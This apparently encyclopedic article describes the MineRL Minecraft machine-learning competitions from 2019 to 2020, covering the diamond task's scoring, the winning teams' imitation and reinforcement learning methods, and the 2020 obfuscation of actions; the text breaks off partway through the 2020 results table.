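# The MineRL competitions: learning Minecraft from human demonstrations and human judgement, 2019 to 2022 and since

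## Minecraft, the diamond task and two ways of learning it

The MineRL competitions (pronounced "mineral") were annual machine learning contests held from 2019 to 2022. Entrants built agents, programs that observe a situation and act in it, to play the video game Minecraft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the series with Microsoft Research and other partners, as part of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In the first three years, the goal was to obtain a diamond. Agents could learn from a large collection of recorded human play but could practise only a little. A second series, BASALT, began in 2021 with tasks that have no programmed score, so people judged the agents by comparing videos of them.

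### The game

Minecraft has no set goal. The player sees a landscape of cubic blocks in the first person, and can break almost any block and place it elsewhere. Players make tools from wood, stone and ore, and better tools let them mine harder materials. In survival mode, the mode that matters here, the player starts with nothing and can die from falls, drowning, lava or the monsters that come out in the dark. The game generates a new world from a random number each time, so players can't memorise where things are. Wilson's *Minecraft still brings in 300K new players each day* reports that in September 2026 the head of Xbox put sales at over 425 million copies.

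Most items in Minecraft depend on other items. *MineRL*, the paper that introduced the recordings (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), counted 371 items and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to collect them all. Minecraft was already a popular testbed, but much of the earlier research used simplified versions with two-dimensional movement or small closed maps. The MineRL organisers wanted agents to play under more or less the same conditions as people.

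### The diamond task

The competition task was ObtainDiamond, an environment (the program in which an agent observes and acts). Each attempt at the task is called an episode. According to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), the agent starts at a random place in a random world, and the episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 frames. A frame, or step, is one observation followed by one action. Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second, so 18,000 frames is 15 minutes of play.

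Fifteen minutes is a fairly short time to find a diamond. A Minecraft player told the BBC that someone familiar with the game should need no more than 20 minutes to find their first diamonds (*Minecraft diamond challenge leaves AI creators stumped*).

The agent sees less than a person does. MineRL's *General Information*, the official documentation, lists a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the number of each of 18 kinds of item in the inventory, and the tool in the agent's hand and how worn it is. The agent can use the movement keys and an attack button, turn the camera by any angle, and give commands to place, equip, craft and smelt things. Crafting is simpler for the agent, which only has to name the product, than for a human player, who has to arrange ingredients in a menu. Even so, the buttons and commands allow about 1.7 million combinations per frame, not counting camera movements.

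A diamond is the last item in a chain of twelve. The environment's reward function is a programmed rule that gives the agent points for what happens in the game. It rewards each item only the first time the agent obtains it in an episode, so a second log earns no points.

| Item | How a player gets it | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | break a tree trunk, by hand at first | 1 | 1 |
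| Planks | craft from a log | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | craft from planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | craft from planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | craft at the table | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | craft from stone | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | craft from stone and sticks | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 | 291 |
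| Iron pickaxe | craft from three ingots and sticks | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | mine with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The last steps are harder than they look in the table. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and only the first earns points. Diamonds are also scarce. In *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, the organisers' proposal for the first contest, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) wrote that iron is 20 times as common. They thought it practically impossible for an agent to reach a diamond by naive random exploration.

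### How to read a score

A team's score was the average of these totals over 100 episodes. An agent that makes everything up to the furnace and the stone pickaxe in every episode scores 99. One that always gets as far as the iron pickaxe scores 547, and the maximum is 1,571.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports a winning average of 61.61 under the restricted rules in 2019. The winning average under those rules in 2021 was 76.97. Most runs must have ended with stone tools or earlier, because a run that mines iron ore by the normal route has at least 131 points, even if it skips the furnace. At an average of 61.61, at most 47 runs in 100 could have mined iron ore, and only if the other 53 ended without a single log. At 76.97, the maximum is 58 in 100, on the same unlikely condition that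 the rest collected nothing.

The points rise steeply because, as Kanervisto and colleagues explain, the organisers wanted to credit agents that come close to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the easy items. An agent that makes a crafting table every time and then stops scores 11, about the same as the 10.94 scored by an agent that makes an iron pickaxe once in 50 episodes and gets nothing in the other 49. A few lucky runs can therefore raise a team's average considerably, since one diamond in 100 episodes adds 15.71 points.

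Scores from later software are not always comparable with competition scores. The current MineRL package has a version of the task that continues to a diamond shovel, which is worth another 2,048 points. A separate environment, *Minecraft Diamond Env*, gives one point for each of the twelve items. An excellent run there can score 11, which in the competition is the score for getting as far as a crafting table.

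### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. At first it acts more or less at random. When the agent receives a reward, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and after enough repetitions the agent acts with some skill. For example, if an agent happens to break a tree trunk and gets a reward for the log, it should become slightly more likely to attack the next trunk.

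An agent acting at random rarely earns a reward in this task. Breaking a trunk by hand takes about three seconds, or sixty frames, of holding the attack button on the same block, and letting go starts the count again. An agent that decided by coin toss on each frame whether to hold the button would need sixty heads in a row, while also keeping the camera still, to earn the first of 1,571 points. When rewards are this rare, RL has almost nothing to learn from. William Guss, who led the organising team, told Scientific American in 2019 (*AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest*) that RL alone would stand no chance. He said an agent acting at random might cut down a tree or two in all the practice the contest allowed.

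Results in the dataset paper support this pessimism. Guss and colleagues tested standard methods on Treechop, a much easier task in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and gets one point per log, up to 64. They cut the actions down to ten and trained each RL method for 1,500 episodes, about 12 million frames. DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, reached 3.73 logs, and A2C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, reached 2.61. Neither beat random button-pressing, which got 3.81. These scores are averages over the best 100 consecutive episodes, so if anything they overstate how well the agents usually did.

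A second difficulty is the long delay between a mistake and its consequence. An agent that walks into deep water doesn't drown until many frames later, and the algorithm has to identify which earlier step was the mistake. Guss and colleagues suspected that such delays explained much of the poor results.

### Learning by example

The alternative is to learn from people who already know how to play. A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, with the observation and action at every frame. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. If players in the recordings hold down the attack button whenever a tree trunk fills the middle of the screen, the network learns to output "attack" for such a picture. Behavioural cloning needs no reward and no practice in the game.

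On Treechop the difference was large. Behavioural cloning averaged 43.9 logs, against 64 for the median human, but its results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 31.46.

Compounding errors, a known weakness of cloning, would produce that kind of spread. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained to Scientific American that once the agent makes a mistake, it is in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, so it makes more mistakes. Suppose a cloned agent turns slightly too far while chopping and walks into a pit. Skilled players seldom fall into pits, so the recordings contain few examples of climbing out, and the network's next prediction is close to a guess. Training does not correct this, because the network learns to match human actions one frame at a time and gets no feedback on the results of its own actions.

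The Treechop result does not show that cloning is better in general. Guss and colleagues also tested Navigate, in which the agent has a compass and must find a spot about 64 metres away. One variant rewards the agent only on arrival, while the other also gives it a small reward at every frame for coming closer.

| Method | Treechop | Navigate, reward on arrival | Navigate, reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
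| Random actions | 3.81 | 1.00 | −4.37 |
| DQN | 3.73 | 0.00 | 55.59 |
| A2C | 2.61 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.23 | 5.57 |
| DQN with demonstrations | 4.16 | 6.00 | 94.96 |
| Median human | 64 | 100 | 164 |

When rewards were frequent, DQN scored ten times as high as cloning, and DQN that first trained on demonstrations did better still. But on Treechop, the same combination barely beat random play. Demonstrations could therefore help RL a great deal, but adding them to a standard algorithm didn't guarantee good results. How to combine the two was an open question, and ObtainDiamond was a hard task to test it on because its twelve rewards were spread over as much as 15 minutes.

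### The recordings

The organisers' collection of demonstrations, MineRL-v0, holds over 60 million frames. The dataset paper gives its length as "500+ hours", but Scientific American gives about 1,000 hours. At 20 frames a second, 60 million frames last about 833 hours.

Guss and colleagues gathered the data by running a public Minecraft server, which players found on the ordinary server lists. Players consented to anonymous recording, installed a plugin, chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to the reward they collected. The plugin saved the messages between the player's computer and the server instead of a video, so the organisers could later replay each session and re-render it with different textures or lighting. They went on to use this against entrants who tuned their agents to the look of the game. The first release drew on 1,002 player sessions.

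Besides ObtainDiamond, the recordings cover several auxiliary tasks. The most useful for the diamond task is ObtainIronPickaxe, which has the same steps except the last. Players typically finish it in under ten minutes. Treechop provides many examples of the first step. The others are Navigate, cooking meat, making a bed, and open-ended survival play, for which the server paid players by time to avoid pushing them towards any particular goal.

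For each task, the researchers set the limit of expert play at the average finishing time of players with at least five years' experience, and most of the recorded demonstrations fell within it. But the players were volunteers on a public server, and the documentation page *Downloading and Sampling The Dataset* on the MineRL site warns that some demonstrations are less than optimal and that others may contain software bugs or deliberate misbehaviour. An agent trained by behavioural cloning copies these flaws too, unless someone filters them out. An archive copy of part of the collection, *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024), is still available.

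### Why the organisers limited practice

With enough practice an agent might have managed without recordings, but the organisers deliberately ruled this out. They explained in their proposal that the best-known RL systems of the time had needed more and more practice. Methods for old Atari games took from 44 million to over 200 million frames to reach human level. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, AlphaStar used 200 years of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five used more than 11,000 years of Dota 2. Guss and colleagues argued that only a shrinking share of the research community had the resources to reproduce such results, let alone improve on them.

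Their second argument was about uses outside games. A simulated player can die a million times at no cost except electricity, but a robot or a self-driving car cannot learn that way, and simulators were not accurate enough to replace real-world training.

The organisers capped each agent's practice at eight million frames, less than a fifth of the lowest Atari figure, and retrained the finalists' agents themselves to enforce the cap. Guss told the BBC that "throwing massive compute at problems isn't necessarily the right way" to advance the field. This is a view about what research should reward, and it is compatible with accepting that large amounts of practice work. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had used them. Google DeepMind's Dreamer later learned to mine diamonds by trial and error without instruction (Sherrer, 2025, *AI Cracks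 Minecraft’s Toughest Challenge Without Help From Humans*), though not under the competition's cap.

The cap also counted only an agent's own practice, which was limited to eight million frames. The agent could study all 60 million frames of human play as often as the training time allowed. The contest therefore measured how little practice an agent needs when it has many recordings of people playing, which is a fair model of a robotics laboratory with plenty of recordings and one fragile robot.

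## 2019: eight million frames and no diamond

No agent found a diamond in the first competition. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, lists 1,132 participants and 662 submissions on its page *NeurIPS 2019 : MineRL Competition*. The winning agent got most of its skill from the recordings of human players and practised only one of the twelve steps in the game.

### Two rounds

In Round 1, teams of up to six people trained agents on their own computers and could submit finished agents up to 25 times. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (2020), by Houghton, Milani and Topin, three of the organisers, points out that a finished agent's score may depend on undocumented changes, a random seed chosen because it gave the best result, or built-in knowledge of the task that is no use elsewhere. A high score is then weak evidence that the learning method is good.

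The organisers used Round 1 only to choose finalists. A committee read the code of each team's best submission, and the 13 highest-scoring teams that had kept to the rules went on to Round 2, where they submitted training code instead of agents. The organisers ran this code themselves, starting from an untrained network with random weights, and tested the resulting agent. Milani and colleagues give the training limits as eight million frames and six days on a fixed type of cloud computer. Guss and colleagues had planned four days, and the BBC and some entrants give that figure.

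Eight million frames are about 111 hours of play, or 444 episodes if each lasts the full 15 minutes. Many agents repeat each action for several frames, because an episode with fewer decisions is easier to learn from. The organisers allowed this but counted the repeated frames towards the eight million. Otherwise, a team that repeated each action for four frames could have had 32 million frames of play.

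To stop teams from hiding a trained network in the code they submitted for retraining, the organisers deleted every file over 4 MB, a size that holds about a million weights at ordinary precision, and cut the machines off from the internet. For the final, they also altered the action space and changed the look of the blocks with Kawaii World, a texture pack the teams had not seen. A hidden network trained on ordinary Minecraft would have had to cope with unfamiliar images, and a simple rule such as "walk towards brown pixels" could have failed completely. Teams did get a different texture pack in advance, so they could check whether their methods still worked when the textures changed.

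The ban on hand-written behaviour was harder to enforce than the limits on frames, hours and megabytes, which could be counted. AIcrowd's *Competition rules* required a model that learns "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". They excluded manually specified policies, as well as rewards that a team had reshaped with hand-coded functions. Otherwise, a person who knows Minecraft could script the twelve steps and leave only the tree-finding to machine learning. The resulting program would play Minecraft decently, but the approach wouldn't help anyone train a robot. Teams could change how the agent received its observations, but they could not program it to switch from one sub-policy to another once it had a certain number of logs. According to Milani and colleagues, the rule prompted many clarifying questions, and the committee spent more hours than expected checking Round 1 code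 for violations.

In Round 2 each team could submit up to five learning procedures, and only its best score counted. This rewarded methods whose results varied a lot between runs, even though the contest was about reproducible training.

### The scores

| Place | Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 | a Q-network for each subtask; recordings, then some practice |
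| 2 | mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 | a hierarchy that learns from recordings only |
| 3 | i4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 | cloning first, then RL |
| 4 | CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 | a cloned controller that picks among groups of actions |
| 5 | UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 | cloning with one network |
| 6 | TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 | RL with a reward inferred from recordings |
| 7 | LAIR | – | 14.73 | a hierarchy pretrained on recordings, then RL |
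| 8 | Elytra | – | 8.25 | RL without human data |
| 9 | karolisram | – | 7.87 | RL without human data |

A dash means the team was not among the top nine in Round 1. The three teams that led Round 1, with 48.42, 46.75 and 37.82 points, are missing from the Round 2 table. They may have withdrawn or broken a rule, or their methods may have done worse after retraining.

Milani and colleagues note that the top three scores were higher on average in Round 2 than in Round 1, even though the game looked different. But the teams kept working between the rounds, with $1,500 of cloud credit each, and the average of the top nine fell from 31.77 to 25.84, so retraining may still have lowered scores.

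For comparison, the human recordings averaged 1,004 points, according to Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*. The three ran the i4DS team, which came third.

### Q-learning with demonstrations

The winning team, CDS, came from research institutes and universities in Moscow. *Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019) describes a hierarchical agent in which one part chooses a subtask, such as collecting logs, and other parts carry it out. Each subtask has its own network, trained with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD).

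Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for slightly less. If the estimates are right, the agent only has to take the action with the highest value. To improve them, the algorithm moves each estimate towards a target that it computes from what happened next:

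$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. If the agent breaks a tree trunk and gets a point, the value of attacking in the last frame before the break goes up. Later the value of attacking one frame earlier goes up too, because that action leads to a situation with a high value. The increase gradually spreads back to the moment when the agent first faced the tree. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes the values from the picture on the screen.

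DQfD, which Todd Hester and colleagues published in 2018, runs the same procedure on recordings of human play. This is not enough by itself, because the recordings contain only the actions that people took. If players always attack a trunk in front of them, the data hold no information about what happens to someone who walks away. The network's value for walking away could then be anything, and if it happened to be higher than the value for attacking, the agent would leave the tree. DQfD prevents this with an extra penalty, the margin loss:

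$$L_E = \max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\,] - Q(s, a_E)$$

The term ℓ is zero for the person's action, a_E, and a fixed positive number, the margin, for all others. The penalty disappears only when the person's action has the highest value by at least the margin. In a follow-up paper, *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) set the margin at 0.4. Suppose the person attacked, and the network gives 5.0 to attacking and 4.8 to walking forward. The penalty is (4.8 + 0.4) − 5.0 = 0.2, and training pushes the values apart until the gap is 0.4.

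Training on the margin loss alone is a form of cloning. Adding the Q-learning loss lets the same network keep learning from the agent's own play. DQfD also has two other terms: one passes rewards back over several frames at once, which speeds up learning, and the other keeps the network's weights small to limit overfitting.

### From recordings to subtasks

CDS took its subtasks from the recordings. For each recording, the team listed the items in the order they appeared in the player's inventory, with the quantities. The resulting chain might begin with six logs, 24 planks, one crafting table, four sticks and one wooden pickaxe. Each item in the chain became a subtask. A network handled the walking and mining, while a separate part of the agent issued the crafting commands in the order given by the chain, so no network had to learn when to craft.

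An agent that moves on after six logs looks a lot like what the rules prohibited, but the number six came from the data, not from a programmer.

CDS trained the network for each subtask on the whole set of iron pickaxe recordings, but treated only the frames from that subtask as expert play. It set the reward for all other frames to zero. It kept those frames because some skills, such as avoiding obstacles and getting out of water, are useful in every subtask.

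CDS also cut the action space to ten combinations, all of which include attacking, and the agent repeated each choice for four frames. An agent that picks at random therefore attacks continuously, so it only has to stay pointed at a tree trunk to get its first log.

### Forgetting the demonstrations

The short list of actions made the recordings less accurate. If a player turns right by ten degrees and up by five while running forward, the conversion changes this to "turn right by five degrees and attack". The data also contains the players' mistakes. As long as the margin loss applies, the agent keeps copying both kinds of error, even where it has found something better through its own practice. CDS found that its agent stopped improving at a certain level.

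To fix this, the team stored human play and the agent's own play in separate memories (replay buffers) and controlled how much of each went into a training batch. Training began with human play only. Once the agent started to practise, the human share fell steadily, reaching zero after a set number of episodes. Skrynnik and colleagues call this forgetting.

In the follow-up paper, an agent with forgetting scored 62 on Treechop, the easy wood-cutting task, against 49 for standard DQfD. Most of the gain may come from lowering the share of human data, even if it never reaches zero. With the ten-action list, an agent that kept the share at a constant 10% did about as well as one that forgot everything, though forgetting made more difference with a cruder list of seven actions. In tests on a simple lunar lander game with good recordings, agents that dropped the recordings too early did poorly.

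In the competition, the log network was the only one that practised in the game. All the other networks learned from recordings alone. CDS made three submissions in Round 2, and they show how much this limited practice was worth:

| Submission | Practice for the log network | Pretraining steps per network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10,000 | 20.72 |
| 2 | 200 episodes of Treechop, 300 of the diamond task | 10,000 | 55.08 |
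| 3 | the same | 50,000 | 61.61 |

It makes sense to focus the practice on collecting wood, since every later item depends on it. Still, the winner of a reinforcement learning contest used trial and error for one step out of twelve. Skrynnik and colleagues also wrote that their results allow the agent to play at the human level, which is hard to reconcile with its average score of 61.61, compared with 1,004 for the human recordings.

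### Where the winning agent got stuck

For the follow-up paper, the team retrained its winning method without limits on time or frames, ran it for 1,000 episodes, and compared it with two versions of a newer method, ForgER. The second, ForgER++, uses a chain of subtasks that the team adjusted by hand. The table gives the number of episodes in which each agent got the item.

| Item | Winning method | ForgER | ForgER++ |
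|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 859 | 882 | 867 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 713 | 744 | 789 |
| Stone pickaxe | 642 | 698 | 751 |
| Iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Furnace | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron ingot | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 57.70 | 74.09 | 104.32 |

The winning method made a stone pickaxe in nearly two thirds of the episodes, but found iron ore in only about one in seven of those. Stone is almost everywhere underground, but an agent has to search for iron, and none of the networks had been trained to do that.

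All three agents made exactly as many furnaces as ingots. A player can build a furnace as soon as there is enough stone, but the agents apparently built one only when they had ore to smelt. A furnace is worth 32 points, and the winning method's average would have been almost 20 points higher if it had made one in every episode in which it had a stone pickaxe. The agent followed the order in the recordings, so it copied a habit that is sensible for human players but scores badly.

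In reporting the official result, Milani and colleagues write that the top team obtained "the penultimate prerequisite item" to a diamond. Taken literally, this is the iron ingot, since the iron pickaxe is the last prerequisite. They may instead have meant the pickaxe, which is the second-to-last item in the whole chain. Both readings are plausible given the table, because at a rate of 12 in 1,000, there is about a 70% chance of at least one iron pickaxe in 100 episodes.

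The BBC suggested that the failure to find a diamond might highlight the advantage of organisations with a lot of computing power. More computing power may help other methods, but the CDS method scored no higher when the team lifted the limits.

### Second place without playing the game

mc_rl, a team from the University of Freiburg and Intel Labs, used none of its eight million frames. Its hierarchical agent learned entirely from recordings and scored 42.41, about twice as much as the CDS submission without practice. The organisers gave the team their main research prize.

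The hierarchy may not have contributed much. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version by the same team that uses a single network for the whole task and learns by plain behavioural cloning. This version scored 74.5 on average, higher than the competition's winner, and made a stone pickaxe in 82% of episodes.

Several fairly mundane choices raised the team's score. Replacing a small image network with a much deeper one raised the average from 27.9 to 49.7. Training on mirror images of the recordings, with left and right also swapped in the actions, helped about as much, since the deep network scored 28.8 without them. Adding the Treechop recordings then brought another large gain. These contain no inventory data, so the team used inventories from random early moments in other recordings.

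The agent also did much better when it drew each action at random according to the network's predicted probabilities than when it always took the most likely action. A likely reason is that an agent that always takes the top choice never takes the uncommon actions that the task needs, and repeats itself when it gets stuck. Amiranashvili and colleagues also tried the pretraining part of DQfD, with its reward term, and it lowered the score. So the Q-learning in the CDS agent probably helped only in the network that went on to practise.

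The 74.5 is not a competition result, however. The team used different textures, because the ones from the final were not public, and reported the best of three training runs. For each run, it tested eight saved versions of the network over 100 episodes each and kept the best. This testing can take 14.4 million frames, more than the whole competition budget. The team could not choose a version by its error on unseen recordings instead, because that error rose during training along with the score in the game.

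UEFDRL, from the University of Eastern Finland, had the same problem. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) say they chose cloning because they expected it to give steady results when the organisers retrained the agent. In their later tests, the score could jump from 9.5 to 13.1 depending on when they stopped training, so the final score of 17.90 depended partly on luck.

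Their agent's other weakness was crafting. In the recordings, players give a crafting command in roughly one frame in a thousand, so a network trained to imitate them sees very few examples. The agent learned to gather wood and make a crafting table, but it seldom placed the table on the ground, which it had to do before it could make a pickaxe. In the final, it made a wooden pickaxe in only a fifth of the games in which it had made a crafting table. After the competition, Kanervisto and colleagues programmed the crafting by hand in three trained agents, which raised their scores by 30%, 37% and 92%. One of these agents then scored 291, the total for reaching an iron ingot, in three games out of 200. The contest rules banned hand-programmed crafting, but CDS got a similar benefit within the rules by taking its crafting commands from the recordings.

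### Cloning first, then practice

The i4DS team tried the most obvious combination. It trained a network by cloning and then let it improve by RL in the game. At first this made the agent much worse. Scheller and colleagues tested their changes one at a time, with three training runs each:

| Training | Average score | Best single episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 16.2 | 163 |
| Cloning, then standard RL | 2.9 | 35 |
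| + replay of old experience | 9.6 | 67 |
| + separate networks for acting and predicting | 15.7 | 99 |
| + advantage clipping | 27.1 | 163 |
| + CLEAR instead of advantage clipping | 37.5 | 163 |
| + both | 39.9 | 163 |

The RL method, IMPALA, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Actions become more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. A cloned agent's results vary a lot between episodes, so the critic is often wrong. When it predicts too much reward, the algorithm discourages actions that were fine. With advantage clipping, the agent learns only from rewards that are higher than predicted.

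The more serious problem was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on something else. The cloned agent dealt with trees in nearly every episode and with iron in very few, so almost all the updates concerned wood and overwrote what the network had learned from people about the later steps. Scheller and colleagues found that standard RL made the agent better at the early items and worse at the late ones, which are worth far more. CLEAR, a method by David Rolnick and colleagues, counters this by penalising the network when its output for stored situations drifts from its earlier output. Replay helped because the agent could learn from each frame many times. The best setting used 15 old frames for every new one.

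The last column of the table is less encouraging. A score of 163 is the total for everything up to iron ore. The cloned agent already reached that score in its best episode, and RL training didn't raise it. Eight million frames of practice made good episodes more common, but the agent didn't learn to do anything it hadn't already learned from the recordings.

CDS avoided this kind of forgetting because its networks were separate. The log network could practise on trees for 500 episodes without affecting the iron network. This is a better argument for a hierarchy than the mc_rl result, although nobody tested it directly under the competition's limits.

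### What the top nine had in common

By the organisers' count, six of the top nine teams used a hierarchy, seven used human data and all nine reduced the action space. The count for hierarchy may be too high, because Milani and colleagues include i4DS's agent, while Scheller and colleagues describe it as one policy for the whole task, with no part that chooses subtasks. The two teams that used no human data ranked last among the nine.

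The reduced action spaces were a problem for the organisers. Some reductions are harmless and come straight from the data, such as dropping actions that human players almost never use. But CDS built attacking into every action, the later mc_rl agent jumps constantly unless it is attacking, and UEFDRL blocked its agent from making axes and from putting away the tool in its hand. These choices relied on a person's knowledge of what works in Minecraft. The rules prohibited a hand-written policy, but a well-chosen list of ten actions can do some of what such a policy would do, and it does not help train agents for other tasks.

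The changes to the action space in the final evidently had not discouraged this enough. Milani and colleagues announced "a more robust restriction on use of domain knowledge" for later contests, and in 2020 the organisers encoded the actions so that entrants could no longer tell which one was attack.

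## 2020: hiding what the actions mean

The hand-made action lists of 2019 were possible only because each action had a readable name. The organisers removed these names for the second competition. In their review of the first contest, Milani and colleagues had announced plans to remove the labels and scramble the actions with a random one-to-one mapping during evaluation. Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, a blog post announcing the 2020 contest, also attributes the change to the hierarchical agents of 2019. Programmers can't write a rule for when an agent should stop chopping if they can't distinguish a log from an iron pickaxe in the inventory data.

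The task, the points and the budget of eight million frames stayed the same. Entrants could train for up to four days on a single graphics card, which the organisers chose because it was roughly the best hardware a consumer might own. They averaged each score over 200 episodes instead of 100.

### An action as 64 numbers

In the ordinary environment, an action is a set of labelled entries, such as attack on or off, a camera turn in degrees, or the name of an item to craft. In the 2020 version, it is a list of 64 numbers, each between about −1 and 1, and no single number has a readable meaning. The environment translates this list into a normal Minecraft action. It also encodes the inventory and the tool in the agent's hand as another 64 numbers before passing them to the agent. The organisers encoded the recordings in the same way so that agents could still learn from them.

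An autoencoder does the translating. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder g that turns an action into a code and a decoder f that turns the code back into an action. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, give the loss that the training minimises:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,d(f(g(y)),\,y) + \text{Hinge}(g(y), Z)\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,\text{Hinge}(f(z), X)\,\big]$$

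X is the set of legal actions, and Z is the set of allowed codes, which are all the vectors of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. Training draws a random legal action y and a random code z, and averages over many draws.

The distance d is the reconstruction error, which measures how much an action changes after passing through the encoder and then the decoder. It uses squared differences for continuous parts of the action, such as the camera, and cross-entropy, a standard error measure for categories, for the rest. If "craft planks" and "craft sticks" had the same code, the decoder could not recover both and the error would stay high. A small error therefore guarantees that the agent can still perform every action in the game. The organisers reduced the error to 10⁻¹² or less, which requires a code with at least as many dimensions as the original actions. They chose 64 dimensions because a larger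 code would have made it harder for RL to learn within the time limit.

A hinge penalty is zero inside the permitted set and grows steadily outside it. Hinge(g(y), Z) keeps the codes inside the box, so entrants know what range of numbers to expect. A code with one number at 1.3, for example, receives a penalty of 0.3. Hinge(f(z), X) applies to decoding, so any code an agent picks from the box should decode to a legal action, at least approximately. Without it, an agent that tried a random code might request a camera turn of several thousand degrees.

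The loss doesn't determine where in the box a given action ends up. Networks trained from different random starting weights will put "attack" in different places, so the organisers could make a new code for the final. The rules prohibited entrants from trying to work out the code by experiment, and knowing the old code would not have helped them in the final.

Guss and colleagues left the pictures unencoded because they wanted to encourage research on learning from pixels. For the final, they again changed the textures and also altered some of the game's dynamics.

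The written rules became stricter too. In 2019 a submission had to learn "without relying heavily on" human knowledge of the game. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* drops the word "heavily". In the page's examples, a team could not reward its agent for approaching tree-like objects but could reward it for reaching situations it had not seen before. The organisers still banned hand-written rules for switching between sub-policies, but a controller could learn when to switch. However, they raised the file limit from 4 to 30 MB and allowed publicly available pretrained networks, as long as nobody had trained them on Minecraft.

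### Getting a list of actions back

Most learning methods that worked on Minecraft choose from a list of actions, but entrants now had to act in a continuous space with 64 dimensions. The eventual winners first tried DDPG, a standard RL method for continuous actions, and found its performance unsatisfactory. Another leading team, NoActionWasted, could not train directly on the encoded actions.

The usual solution was K-means discretisation, which groups the actions in human recordings into a fixed list. The organisers' tutorial, *K-means exploration*, reduces 100,000 encoded actions from the tree-chopping recordings to about 30. The algorithm starts with K points, called centres. It assigns each recorded action to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The agent can then choose only from the K centres.

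This method requires no knowledge of what any code means. It relies on people using only a small part of what the controls allow, and on similar actions having similar codes. An agent that picks centres at random still does things that people do, like walking forward while attacking, whereas one that picks random points in the box mostly does not.

The weakness of K-means is that it ignores how much an action matters and considers only how often it occurs and how far it is from the others. Suppose the code were a single number instead of 64, and 10,000 recorded frames contained three actions:

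- walking straight ahead, 5,000 times, with code 0.0
- walking while turning slightly, 4,990 times, with code 0.2
- crafting, 10 times, with code 1.0

Crafting makes up one frame in a thousand, about the same as in the real recordings. K-means tries to make the sum of squared distances from each action to its centre as small as possible. With K = 2 it has two reasonable options:

| Grouping | Centres | Sum of squared distances |
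|---|---|---|
| walking; turning and crafting | 0.0 and 0.2016 | 6.4 |
| walking and turning; crafting | 0.0999 and 1.0 | 99.9 |

The first option is far better by this measure. The ten crafting frames shift the second centre from 0.2 to 0.2016. That presumably decodes to "walk while turning", so the agent can never craft anything, including a wooden pickaxe, however well it learns. With K = 3, crafting has its own centre. But real players walk and turn in many slightly different ways, and extra centres go towards separating those until crafting is the largest remaining source of error.

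Team NoActionWasted found that using fewer clusters left out rare but important actions, and used 150. Team michal_opanowicz used 120. MajiManji, another finalist, kept a separate list of actions that are rare overall but occur in most recorded episodes, and had its agent try one of these at random from time to time. karolisram (2021) reported in the forum post *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that some agents ended up with no action for looking up. Once such an agent tilts its camera towards the ground, it cannot raise it again to find a tree.

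Despite this, K-means became the standard method. At least four of the top nine teams used it in 2020, and the organisers' example code in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021* still begins with it.

### The scores, with one removed

The organisers' report lists cit-ec.de, a team from Bielefeld University, first with 72.51 points. But Kanervisto and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2021 report that the original winner was later disqualified for breaking the rules, so HelloWorld's 39.55 is the best valid score of 2020.

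| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| cit-ec.de (disqualified) | 6.40 | 72.51 | a network that learns to outline rewarding objects |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 | five agents and a learned selector |
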